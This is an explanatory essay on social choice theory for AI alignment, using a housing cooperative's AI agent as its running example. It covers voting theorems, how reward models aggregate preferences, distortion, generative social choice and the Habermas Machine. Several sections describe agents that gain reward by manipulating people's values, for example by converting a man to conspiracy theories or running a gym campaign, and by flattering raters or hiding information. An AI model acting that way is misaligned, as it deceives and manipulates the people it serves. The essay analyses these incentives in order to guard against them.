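Suppose the housing cooperative can afford one of three things: a roof repair, a playground or an addition to its savings. Of the 100 members, 51 rank the roof first, the playground second and savings third. The other 49 rank the playground first, savings second and the roof third. Majority rule picks the roof, which beats each alternative by 51 votes to 49. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, picks the playground, with 149 points to the roof's 102 and 49 for savings. Both results are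 defensible. The roof is the first choice of most members, but 49 rank it last, while nobody ranks the playground last.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that any rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking should meet. The rule should accept any combination of individual rankings, and it should return a complete ranking that never goes in circles. If every member prefers A to B, the group ranking should put A above B. The group's order of A and B should also depend only on how members order those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only kind of rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which one fixed member's preferences prevail whatever the others want.

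The Borda count violates independence. If the members remove savings from the list, the roof beats the playground by 51 points to 49, although nobody has changed how they rank the two. Majority rule satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. For example, 99 members might split into three equal groups that rank the options roof–playground–savings, playground–savings–roof and savings–roof–playground. Two thirds then prefer the roof to the playground, two thirds the playground to savings, and two thirds savings to the roof.

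So no formula can settle every question for the cooperative and meet all of Arrow's conditions, but many questions still have a clear answer. Majority rule works well with two options, and with three it often produces no circle, as in the 51–49 case. Arrow's theorem also covers only rules that take rankings as input. A rule that used the strength of members' feelings would not be subject to it, provided those strengths could be compared between members.

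*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual solution is to relax independence, which leaves many rules to choose from. In its example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each produce a different winner. The cooperative therefore has to choose a rule and write it into the mandate, preferably before anyone knows which option would win under it.

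The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance and under which at least three options can win. It shows that unless the rule is a dictatorship, some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. Under the Borda count, for example, members who want the roof can pretend to like the playground least.

| Borda points | Roof | Playground | Savings |
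|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rankings | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| Savings removed from the list | 51 | 49 | – |
| 47 roof supporters put the playground last | 102 | 102 | 96 |
| 48 roof supporters put the playground last | 102 | 101 | 97 |

The theorem does not show that such opportunities are common or easy to spot. In this example, the 48 voters need to know roughly how everyone else will vote, and an agent that publishes running totals would give them that information.

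The theorem also doesn't cover some questions. With two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Nor does taking the median when members choose a number and each just wants the result to be close to the one they prefer. The top-floor member could pull an average up to 40% by demanding 100% for the roof, but the median would stay at the 20% that the other three want. However, a member with rain coming through her ceiling has no more effect on the result than one who slightly favours a new roof.

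### How a reward model counts votes

A reward model that learns its scores from many people's comparisons is also an aggregation rule. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that one set of scores lies behind everybody's choices and treats disagreement as noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the disagreement is real, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model free to give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key identity behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

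The result is easy to reproduce for the cooperative. If members compare every pair of options equally often and always choose the one they prefer, the best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for the playground, 0 for the roof and −0.80 for savings. A model with these scores predicts that 67% of members prefer the playground to the roof, but 49% do. The error arises because each option has only one score. Members always choose the playground over savings but choose the roof over savings barely half the time, so the playground's score has to be well above the roof's.

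Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that are widely acceptable over those that divide people. A cooperative might want that, although critics complain that the rule favours bland options. But the trainer has adopted the rule without deciding to, and small technical choices can replace it with another. Many developers, for example, reduce each comparison to the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The roof wins two, the playground one and savings none, so the roof now ranks first even though the members' answers are the same.

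Dependence on the list of options matters more for an agent than for an election official, because the agent often writes the list. Suppose the agent offers only the roof and one playground, and the roof wins. It then adds a second playground design that everyone likes slightly less than the first. The rankings now have the same pattern as before, with the second playground in place of savings, and the first playground beats the roof by 149 points to 102. Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates clones. When people vote only for their first choice, a clone hurts the similar option by splitting the vote, but under the Borda count it can help that option.

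Language models often produce clones, which are different wordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy: giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases count roughly as one. Someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as paraphrases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to estimate a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the disagreement between raters without any labels for it. An agent could take a question to the general meeting when the spread is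 wide, which seems more useful than calculating a precise average of two opposed camps.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should draw on social choice theory to choose their aggregation rules deliberately. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to make answers to factual questions more accurate because a varied group is less likely to miss something. One of their proposals replaces the single rater with a jury. Each juror ranks the possible answers, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the model learns from the result. The cooperative cannot retrain the model inside its agent, but it can do the equivalent by having members rank the options and telling the agent which rule to apply.

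Theorists then began testing reward models against the standards used for voting rules. The most basic standard is unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that when a reward model has to compute its scores from an option's features, standard training and a broad family of generalisations of it can fail even this standard.

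An extreme invented case shows how. Suppose the model sees only one feature, the amount that each option will add to the cooperative's funds over ten years: £100,000 for the roof in avoided damage, £1,000 for savings in interest, and nothing for the playground. The score is a constant θ times that amount, and training has to find θ. At θ = 0, the pull on θ is the sum, over all pairs, of the net votes for the option with more money times the difference in thousands of pounds:

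2 × 100 (roof over playground) + 2 × 99 (roof over savings) − 100 × 1 (playground over savings) = 298

The sum is positive, so θ is positive and savings score higher than the playground, although all 100 members prefer the playground. A two-vote majority on a pair with a large difference has outweighed a unanimous vote on a pair with a small difference. Real models use thousands of features, so such clashes are harder to find by inspection, but they can still occur in principle. Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed the same failure in richer kinds of model.

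Another standard, pairwise majority consistency, says that if the majority's preferences on all pairs fit into one ranking, the rule should return that ranking. In the cooperative, that ranking is roof, playground, savings, so the Borda count fails this standard. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that Ge and colleagues recovered guarantees by adapting a different kind of voting rule to scores computed from features. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) violates the two standards less often than ordinary training does, on both synthetic and real preference data.

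### Distortion: what a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that skip the Pell Grant, a subsidy for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, which slightly helps most users and badly harms those who need the money.

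Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of what was possible. Each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, who chooses A over B with probability

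1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are what the two options are worth to that person, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, someone with everything at stake chooses correctly 99% of the time, and someone with a tenth as much at stake does so 62% of the time. Hesitation therefore carries some information about strength of feeling.

Pooled comparisons do not carry enough information about how strongly people care. Suppose 19 of the cooperative's 100 members cannot manage the stairs. Each of them values a lift at 1 and a redecorated hallway at 0, while each of the other 81 values the hallway at 0.1 and the lift at 0. The lift is worth 19 in total and the hallway 8.1. With β = 5, the hallway still wins the pooled comparisons, by 50.5% to 49.5%. The 19 care ten times as much as their neighbours, but the rate at which they choose their preferred option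 is only about four times as far from 50%, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues use a similar population to prove that some loss is unavoidable. If a small group badly needs one option out of many, they can set the numbers so that every comparison comes out even. No method can then pick out the valuable option except by luck. When each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

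(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. More reliable choosers make the guarantee worse, because people who never hesitate reveal nothing about strength.

Standard preference training does worse than this limit. If the model can move any distance from its starting point, worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β, twice the unavoidable level, and at most of the order of β². In practice, developers penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, and distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three options, in which most comparisons involve one that the starting model hardly ever produces. Training mainly fits the score of that option and ranks the other two in the wrong order, although the model can realistically choose only between those two. For some ways of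 selecting the pairs to compare, distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring each answer. For the cooperative's 51–49 split, it chooses the roof every time. When majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), it picks at random among the options in the cycle. A chatbot that answers the same question a million times can spread its answers across those options, but a cooperative with one repair budget would get only one result from a random draw.

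These bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used real people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. The paper's method, which extends the optimal guarantee to every group named in advance, reduced this to 1.08. It gives different groups different answers, which works for coffee and could work for the hours when a contractor may drill on each floor, but cannot help with a roof that everyone shares.

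Asking each person for a second comparison also helps. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to reconstruct the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not. The answers have to stay linked to the person who gave them, so a cooperative that pools its questionnaires anonymously, answer by answer, loses this information. It could instead ask members how strongly they feel, but that gives them a new opportunity to exaggerate.

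### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

All of this assumes that the group's goal should be built from its members' preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). A ranking omits the reasons behind it. One member may put the playground first for her children, another because it would raise the price of his flat, and a third to annoy the neighbour under the roof. People may also have no settled preference between options that differ in kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For the cooperative's agent, these would be the standards of a good building manager.

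Members who disagree about the roof might well agree that a good manager obtains several quotes and never hides a surveyor's report. But they would still have to settle the wording of these standards, and aggregate their views wherever they disagreed. The proposal therefore reduces the number of questions that need a vote but still requires a voting rule. The criticism is strongest for preferences that have not formed yet, like those about replacing the gas boiler, because any ranking the agent collects will partly reflect how it asked. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar doubt about attempts to correct such effects, since the "true" values behind people's answers may not exist.

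Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, object to using a single score because it lets any gain compensate for any loss, and some trades are illegitimate however large the gain. In their example, a helpful answer does not excuse a breach of privacy. Likewise, 99 members who would enjoy storing bicycles on the fire escape should not be able to outvote the one who may need to use it. The natural solution is for the mandate to state such limits separately and to apply the aggregation rule only to options that respect them. This leaves open who sets the limits and how the members can change them.

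### When nobody has listed the options

Every rule so far starts from a list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) addresses questions without such a list, such as "What should the cooperative be like in twenty years?" Members answer in their own words. A language model then predicts how any member would rate any statement, and writes new statements that a given set of members would rate highly. The result is a slate, a short list of statements that represents members' views in proportion to how many hold them.

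With 100 members and a slate of five, each statement represents 20 people. The model first searches for the statement that at least 20 members would rate as highly as possible. The procedure assigns that statement to the 20 who would rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the remaining members until the slate is full. Suppose 60 members care most about low charges, 20 about children and 20 about durable repairs, and each group has a statement that suits only its own members. The slate will contain three statements on charges, one on children and one on repairs.

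Fish and colleagues prove that the slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. If 20 or more members would all rate some possible statement at 5 or more, then at least one of them receives a statement that they rate at 5 or more, and the same holds for every other rating. This is because the whole group was still waiting when its first member was set aside, so a statement that 20 people would rate at 5 or more was available, and the procedure must have chosen one at least as good. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody thought of. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the method as the only one so far with provable guarantees of representation. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, looks for one statement that a whole group can accept.

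The proof assumes that the model does both jobs perfectly. It also assumes that one statement can express a member's whole view of the topic, so a member who cares equally about charges and children may find only half of that view on the slate. Large groups are harder to handle because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues show that using small samples of members can fail badly if opinions have no pattern, but a sample of fixed size is enough for a group of any size if opinions vary along a limited number of dimensions.

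They tested the method on American opinion about abortion. One hundred US residents described their views at length and rated five example statements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the predicting and writing. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs with different ratings in the right order 87% of the time. The model was poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used a conventional clustering method for that step.

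A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated the finished slate. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements in one go, the figure was 78. The matching raises the ratings of both slates, and a difference of six people in 100 on a single topic is small, so the pilot is better evidence that a language model can summarise opinion well than that the more elaborate procedure is worth using. The procedure did come closer to the proportional ideal. The largest group whose members would all have been better suited by the same statement from the rival slate had five people for the new method and nine for the simple one, both below the 20 needed for a violation.

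In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. If the model finds statements with only half the support of the best ones, a group must be twice as large to be sure of representation, which in the cooperative means 40 members instead of 20. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, a group may end up two points worse off than the original guarantee allows. Their version beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, but the scores came from another set of GPT-4o predictions, not from the people concerned.

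Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that does not rely on the model. Participants would vote on the slate alongside other participants' statements, and the group would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group. This would suit a cooperative drafting a mandate. The agent still could not determine what to buy, because a representative slate preserves the members' disagreement, which has to be resolved to set a budget. A predicted rating also does not show that the member has formed a preference.

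### How much the members would have to tell one another

Better aggregation often requires more information from each member. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) studies how much communication is needed for alignment. In its model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with high probability, every pair ends up with nearly the same estimate for every objective. Nayebi proves lower bounds on the communication this takes in the hardest cases. With enough people or objectives, the amount required becomes impractical, even for perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power.

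Under this definition, the cooperative's 100 members and their agent form 5,050 pairs, so a mandate with 20 objectives requires 101,000 agreements. Doubling the membership would roughly quadruple that. One message can establish many agreements at once, and members who already think alike need to exchange very little, so the count does not predict how long the general meeting will take. A cooperative can also settle for less than Nayebi's standard. Members can accept the result of a vote even if their estimates still differ, and an agent can act on a ranking of three options without knowing how much each member values each option.

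Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values in a machine, and that groups have to agree on a smaller set of objectives or rank them. For the cooperative, this favours a mandate that sets a few objectives and firm limits and names who decides the rest.

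## Theory: values that change while the agent is at work

A mandate with a few objectives and firm limits still records only what the members wanted on the day they voted. A cooperative's preferences change while the agent works, but voting rules and assistance games mostly treat them as fixed.

Members change their minds, partly because of what they do. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys decades of research showing that after people choose between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference to begin with. A member who votes for the heat pump without much conviction may strongly support it a year later.

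A group's preference can also change without any member changing their mind. The roof repair beat the playground by 51 votes to 49. If two of the repair's supporters sell their flats to families who prefer the playground, the playground wins the next vote.

The agent also influences members' values, because it describes the options and decides which problems they hear about first. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If an AI system can change such beliefs, an agent can probably also persuade members to want a gym.

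*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that terms such as "consent" can change meaning after they are written down, partly because AI systems change the circumstances. The cooperative's mandate might require residents' consent before any work inside a flat. That requirement is clear when residents answer their own email, but less clear when their AI assistants answer for them.

### A reward function that the agent can change

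Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add one element to the standard model of a learning agent. Normally the agent observes the state of the world, s, takes an action, a, and receives a reward from a fixed function R. In their version the function is R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including beliefs and moods. The agent's action affects both the world and the person, so the next situation follows the probabilities

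P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A campaign for a gym changes preferences, θ, without changing the state of the building, s. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how θ develops with the agent and how it would have developed if the agent had done nothing. They model one person, but suggest that θ could also represent a group's combined preferences.

Someone now has to decide which θ counts. Suppose the cooperative's agent plans two periods ahead. Carrying on as now is worth 5 a period. The agent could instead spend the first period promoting a gym, which is worth nothing, and open the gym in the second. The members value the gym at 2 today and would value it at 12 after the campaign. They would still value carrying on at 5 a period.

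| Values that count | Carrying on | Promoting the gym | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: today's values throughout | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Carry on |
| Current: the values held in each period | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 12 = 12 | Promote |
| Final: the values held at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 12 = 12 | Promote |
| Agreed: every set of values the members could come to hold | 10 | 2 or 12 | Carry on |

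#### Current and final values

Judging each period by the values members hold at the time rewards the agent for turning them into people who are easier to please. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores -100 because he does not want it, but each later one scores 100 because he has become a believer. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring plan is to convert him. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

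The temptation grows as the agent plans further ahead. If the members would value the gym at v a period after the campaign, then over H periods the campaign pays when

(H − 1) × v > 5 × H

With two periods, v must exceed 10. With twelve, about 5.5 is enough, and over a long enough future any v above 5 is enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and no way back to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

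Making the agent short-sighted solves only part of the problem. An agent that considers only the present period prefers ignoring the gym, by 5 to 0, but still has a reason to mislead members when that brings an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but erodes trust over time, and YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid it.

Final values give the agent even more freedom, because they leave out how people felt along the way. If today's members hated the campaign enough to rate the first period at −3, it would fail by 10 to 9 under current values, but it would still pass under final values if the converted members no longer minded. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual training of language models, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

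#### Initial values

Holding the agent to the members' first-year values prevents the gym campaign, but it also makes the agent ignore changes of mind that the members reach on their own. Suppose they come to value a gym at 12 without any prompting. The agent still carries on, and they get 5 in a period when they could have had 12. If the members could order the gym themselves, the agent would have a reason to stop them changing their minds, because the gym is worth less than carrying on by their first-year values.

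Serving a person's initial values does not always rule out influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him in that life even though he is miserable.

#### Agreed values

Their own proposal lets the agent act only if the outcome scores at least as high as inaction under every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the plans that pass, the agent avoids any plan if another scores higher under some of those values and no lower under the rest. The gym fails because it scores 2 under today's values, while inaction scores 10. Teaching members to bleed their own radiators might pass if they would be glad of it both before and after learning how.

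The drawback is that inaction always passes, and often nothing else does. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real settings, and Carroll and colleagues concede that it may be too restrictive. The rule would be stricter still if a group applied it member by member, since a plan could be blocked by the present or possible future values of any one of 100 people. It is also unclear what inaction means for an agent that holds a maintenance budget. If it means making no repairs, the agent would be comparing its plans with leaving a roof to leak.

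Carroll and colleagues examine four more objectives, including the short-sighted one. One uses the values people would have developed without the agent, and another forbids the agent to change how people's values develop. Both prevent the gym campaign, but they also keep the agent from helping people improve their judgement. The last treats one set of values as correct, so somebody has to choose that set.

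These examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, not how often. But the agent in the model already knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change, so the difficulty would remain even if the cooperative surveyed its members perfectly.

### Agents that hold people to their old values

Tomašev and colleagues estimate what lock-in might cost as circumstances change. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, rather than one agent serving a group. A person's values, V, move towards whatever suits present circumstances, E. The assistant keeps a picture of those values, M, and pulls the person back towards it. Without the effects of neighbours and random exploration, the equations are

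change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast people learn from circumstances and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, people end up behind by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

In the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. With α at 0.5, the lag is six times as long as without the assistant.

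The people affected would probably not notice that the assistant was holding them back. The gap between their values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v/λ whatever α is, so an assistant that holds them back a lot seems to fit them as well as one that barely does. In the model, people rely on the assistant according to how well it seems to fit, which leads to what Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". After a sudden large change in circumstances, simulated people with a weak assistant (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong one (α = 0.5) stayed out of step and kept using it heavily.

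The lag gets worse if circumstances include rules that members make themselves. Members attached to their old wants vote for the old rules, which give them less reason to change. If rules adjust to members as fast as members adjust to circumstances, then without an assistant's pull, change runs at half the speed of outside events. When α equals λ, it runs at a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

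Much of this follows from the paper's assumptions that the assistant can pull people only towards their past, which makes any pull harmful, and that E is by definition the right thing to value. A real agent can also pull people towards something new, as the gym campaign does, and nobody can tell a cooperative what its E is. These differences weaken the paper's main remedy, which is to relax the pull and update faster whenever a person's values are far from E. An agent cannot measure that distance without its own view of what the members ought to want.

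The simpler remedy, a higher λ, doesn't require such a view. An agent holds people back less if it frequently updates its picture of their values, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could make it swing back and forth. But an agent that tracks current values and also plans ahead has a strong incentive to run the gym campaign.

### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

If fire drills replaced the gym in this example and every number stayed the same, the members would value the drills at 2 today and at 12 once the agent had explained how fast smoke fills a stairwell. Most people would now want the agent to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story can reverse the verdict even though the mathematics is unchanged. Something outside the model therefore has to distinguish good influence from bad. *Value Malleability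 and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, adds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, so banning all influence would not solve the problem.

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on what an agent may do to people's preferences. One is that people should endorse the course of events in retrospect. This would rule out a campaign that members came to regret, but it would allow the gym, because members who had been converted to liking gyms would endorse it. Their endorsement would also be more sincere if the manipulation had been more thorough.

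Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would weigh a person's past, present and expected future values together. With equal weight on today's and tomorrow's values, the gym scores (2 + 12) / 2 = 7, which is less than the 10 for carrying on. But the gym would score higher than carrying on if a stronger campaign raised its later value above 18, so this rule too can reward the agent for persuading harder.

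Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits caps how far people's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline such as non-intervention. If the campaign could add at most 4 points, the gym would reach 6, which is too little to justify the campaign over two periods but enough over seven, by 36 to 35. They therefore also cap the total shift over time. But Kanwal and Tran accept that non-intervention is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. If the members have always refused to pay for a ramp because they never listened to the neighbour in a wheelchair, the cap limits how far their preferences may move towards paying for one.

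They also require that the agent not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This is probably the most usable test for a cooperative, because a surveyor or a sceptical member can check a claim about running costs without settling what anyone ought to value. It rules out lies and some misleading omissions, but not a campaign that repeats accurate statements every week alongside a photograph of a smiling neighbour on a rowing machine.

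Under their remaining limits, the agent should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, and it should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The agent could meet the first limit by weakening those commitments. As for the second, renting gym equipment for six months keeps the building's options open, but it may not undo the change in the members.

Another test is whether people directed the change themselves. If the general meeting asks the agent to argue equally well for and against a gym, the members have at least chosen to be persuaded. But current members are also authorising a change in future members, some of whom may not have been there to agree. Some experiences also change people in ways they cannot judge beforehand, so members may consent to the campaign without giving informed consent to its result.

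Kanwal and Tran leave open what to measure, how large each cap should be and which baseline to use, and say that deciding which changes count as improvements takes further value judgements. The cooperative can still require a vote before any campaign and an independent check of the facts. These steps don't settle whether a change is legitimate, but they can happen before the members' values change.

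### Who may rewrite the mandate

Even if the members' values have changed for good reasons, those who wrote the old mandate may still want to keep it, much as legislators try to protect an agency from coalitional drift under a later majority. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1989 that legislators who insulate an agency from their successors also weaken their own control over it.

Such insulation is harder to defend in a cooperative, where the next majority is the agent's principal and may arrive soon. If a tenth of the flats change hands each year, by the seventh year most members will never have voted on the mandate.

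*Supermajority amendment* gives the most protection to the members who wrote the mandate. Suppose that 60 of the 100 members adopt a mandate for cheap repairs, that sellers come from both camps in proportion to their size, and that every buyer opposes the mandate. Its supporters fall below half after two years. If an amendment needs 67 votes, its opponents must wait until the sixth year, so for about four years a majority lives under a mandate it wants to change. That delay is hard to justify for spending priorities, but it makes more sense for the rule that keeps the fire escape clear, which exists to protect a few people from a majority.

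A *sunset clause* ends the agent's mandate on a fixed date unless the members vote to keep it. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit for constitutions and laws in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any given time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that their laws should lapse then. Madison replied that this risked a period with no government at all. Similarly, a cooperative could lose its heating if its agent's mandate expired in January.

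Like a sunset clause, *scheduled renewal* forces a vote on a fixed date, but the old mandate stays in force until the members agree on a new one. This matters when they are divided. Suppose 49 members support the old mandate and the other 51 want to replace it but are split between two alternatives. Under a sunset clause the mandate lapses, while under scheduled renewal it continues against the wishes of a majority. A compromise is to replace the full mandate with a caretaker one that covers only emergencies and existing bills. This keeps the boiler running and gives both sides a reason to settle.

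A vote on either date is more useful than a standing right to amend, because people rarely revise the AI agents that act for them, as records from one public platform show. The group can also use the vote to check whether the agent's behaviour has shifted as it learned. Experiments have measured such shifts.

*Separating trial goals from authorised ones* lets members explore a change before they commit to it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a community choosing between local energy projects. An AI system works out the consequences of prioritising energy output or land preservation while the authorised goal stays in force. Residents compare the results, and may keep the old goal or reject every option. A new goal takes effect only when the body with authority approves it, so a resident who tells the system that she now prefers open fields does not change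 the project.

So the cooperative's agent can draft a budget that includes a gym but can't spend from it. Zhu and colleagues expect the comparisons to take time, delay useful changes and influence people through which alternatives are shown. They also warn that some software for replaying an agent's work along a different path can repeat actions that affect the outside world, so a building manager might order the same boiler twice. Their evidence is their own analysis of hypothetical cases, and they note that an ordinary planning tool with saved versions and an approval step may work just as well.

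A trial protects the members' money better than their judgement, because a vivid plan for a gym also promotes the gym. A renewal vote has the same weakness, because it records what members value on the day, regardless of how they came to value it. The cooperative could roughly estimate the agent's influence by recording everyone's priorities before a campaign and sending the material to only half the flats at first. If support for the gym rises from 20% to 60% in those flats and stays at 20% in the others, the campaign probably caused the rise. Neighbours talk to each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

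## Experiments on finding out what individuals and groups would choose

Sending the gym material to only half the flats would be a small experiment. Researchers have run larger ones on an earlier step, in which an AI system works out what people want, or how they would vote, before acting for them. Some of these experiments cover whole groups and others cover one named person at a time.

### The Habermas Machine

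The best-known experiment on groups is Google DeepMind's test of the Habermas Machine, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Unlike generative social choice, the system looks for a single statement that a whole group will endorse.

A typical group consisted of five adults from the UK who considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. A language model used the opinions to draft many candidate statements, and a second model, the personalised reward model, predicted how each person would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The participants ranked the leading statements themselves, and everyone wrote a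 private critique of the winner. The system repeated the drafting and the simulated election with the critiques added. Finally, the participants ranked the revised statements and chose between the original winner and the revised one. A round took about 15 minutes, and the participants never spoke to one another.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The mediators were amateurs and the comparison left out the critique round, so it doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional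 who could revise a draft. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they see last, so in another 50 groups the researchers compared later statements written with and without access to the critiques. The groups ranked those written with access higher.

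Participants' own views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not grow among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It grew similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general.

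The effect on minorities was mixed. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of members. An analysis of the texts found that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the revised statements gave them more than their share. Yet the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

In a further test, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts. But the sessions had no expert witnesses, the machine did not check facts, and the final survey came straight after the discussion, so the experiment could not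 show whether the changes were well informed or lasting.

#### Criticism and the 2026 follow-up

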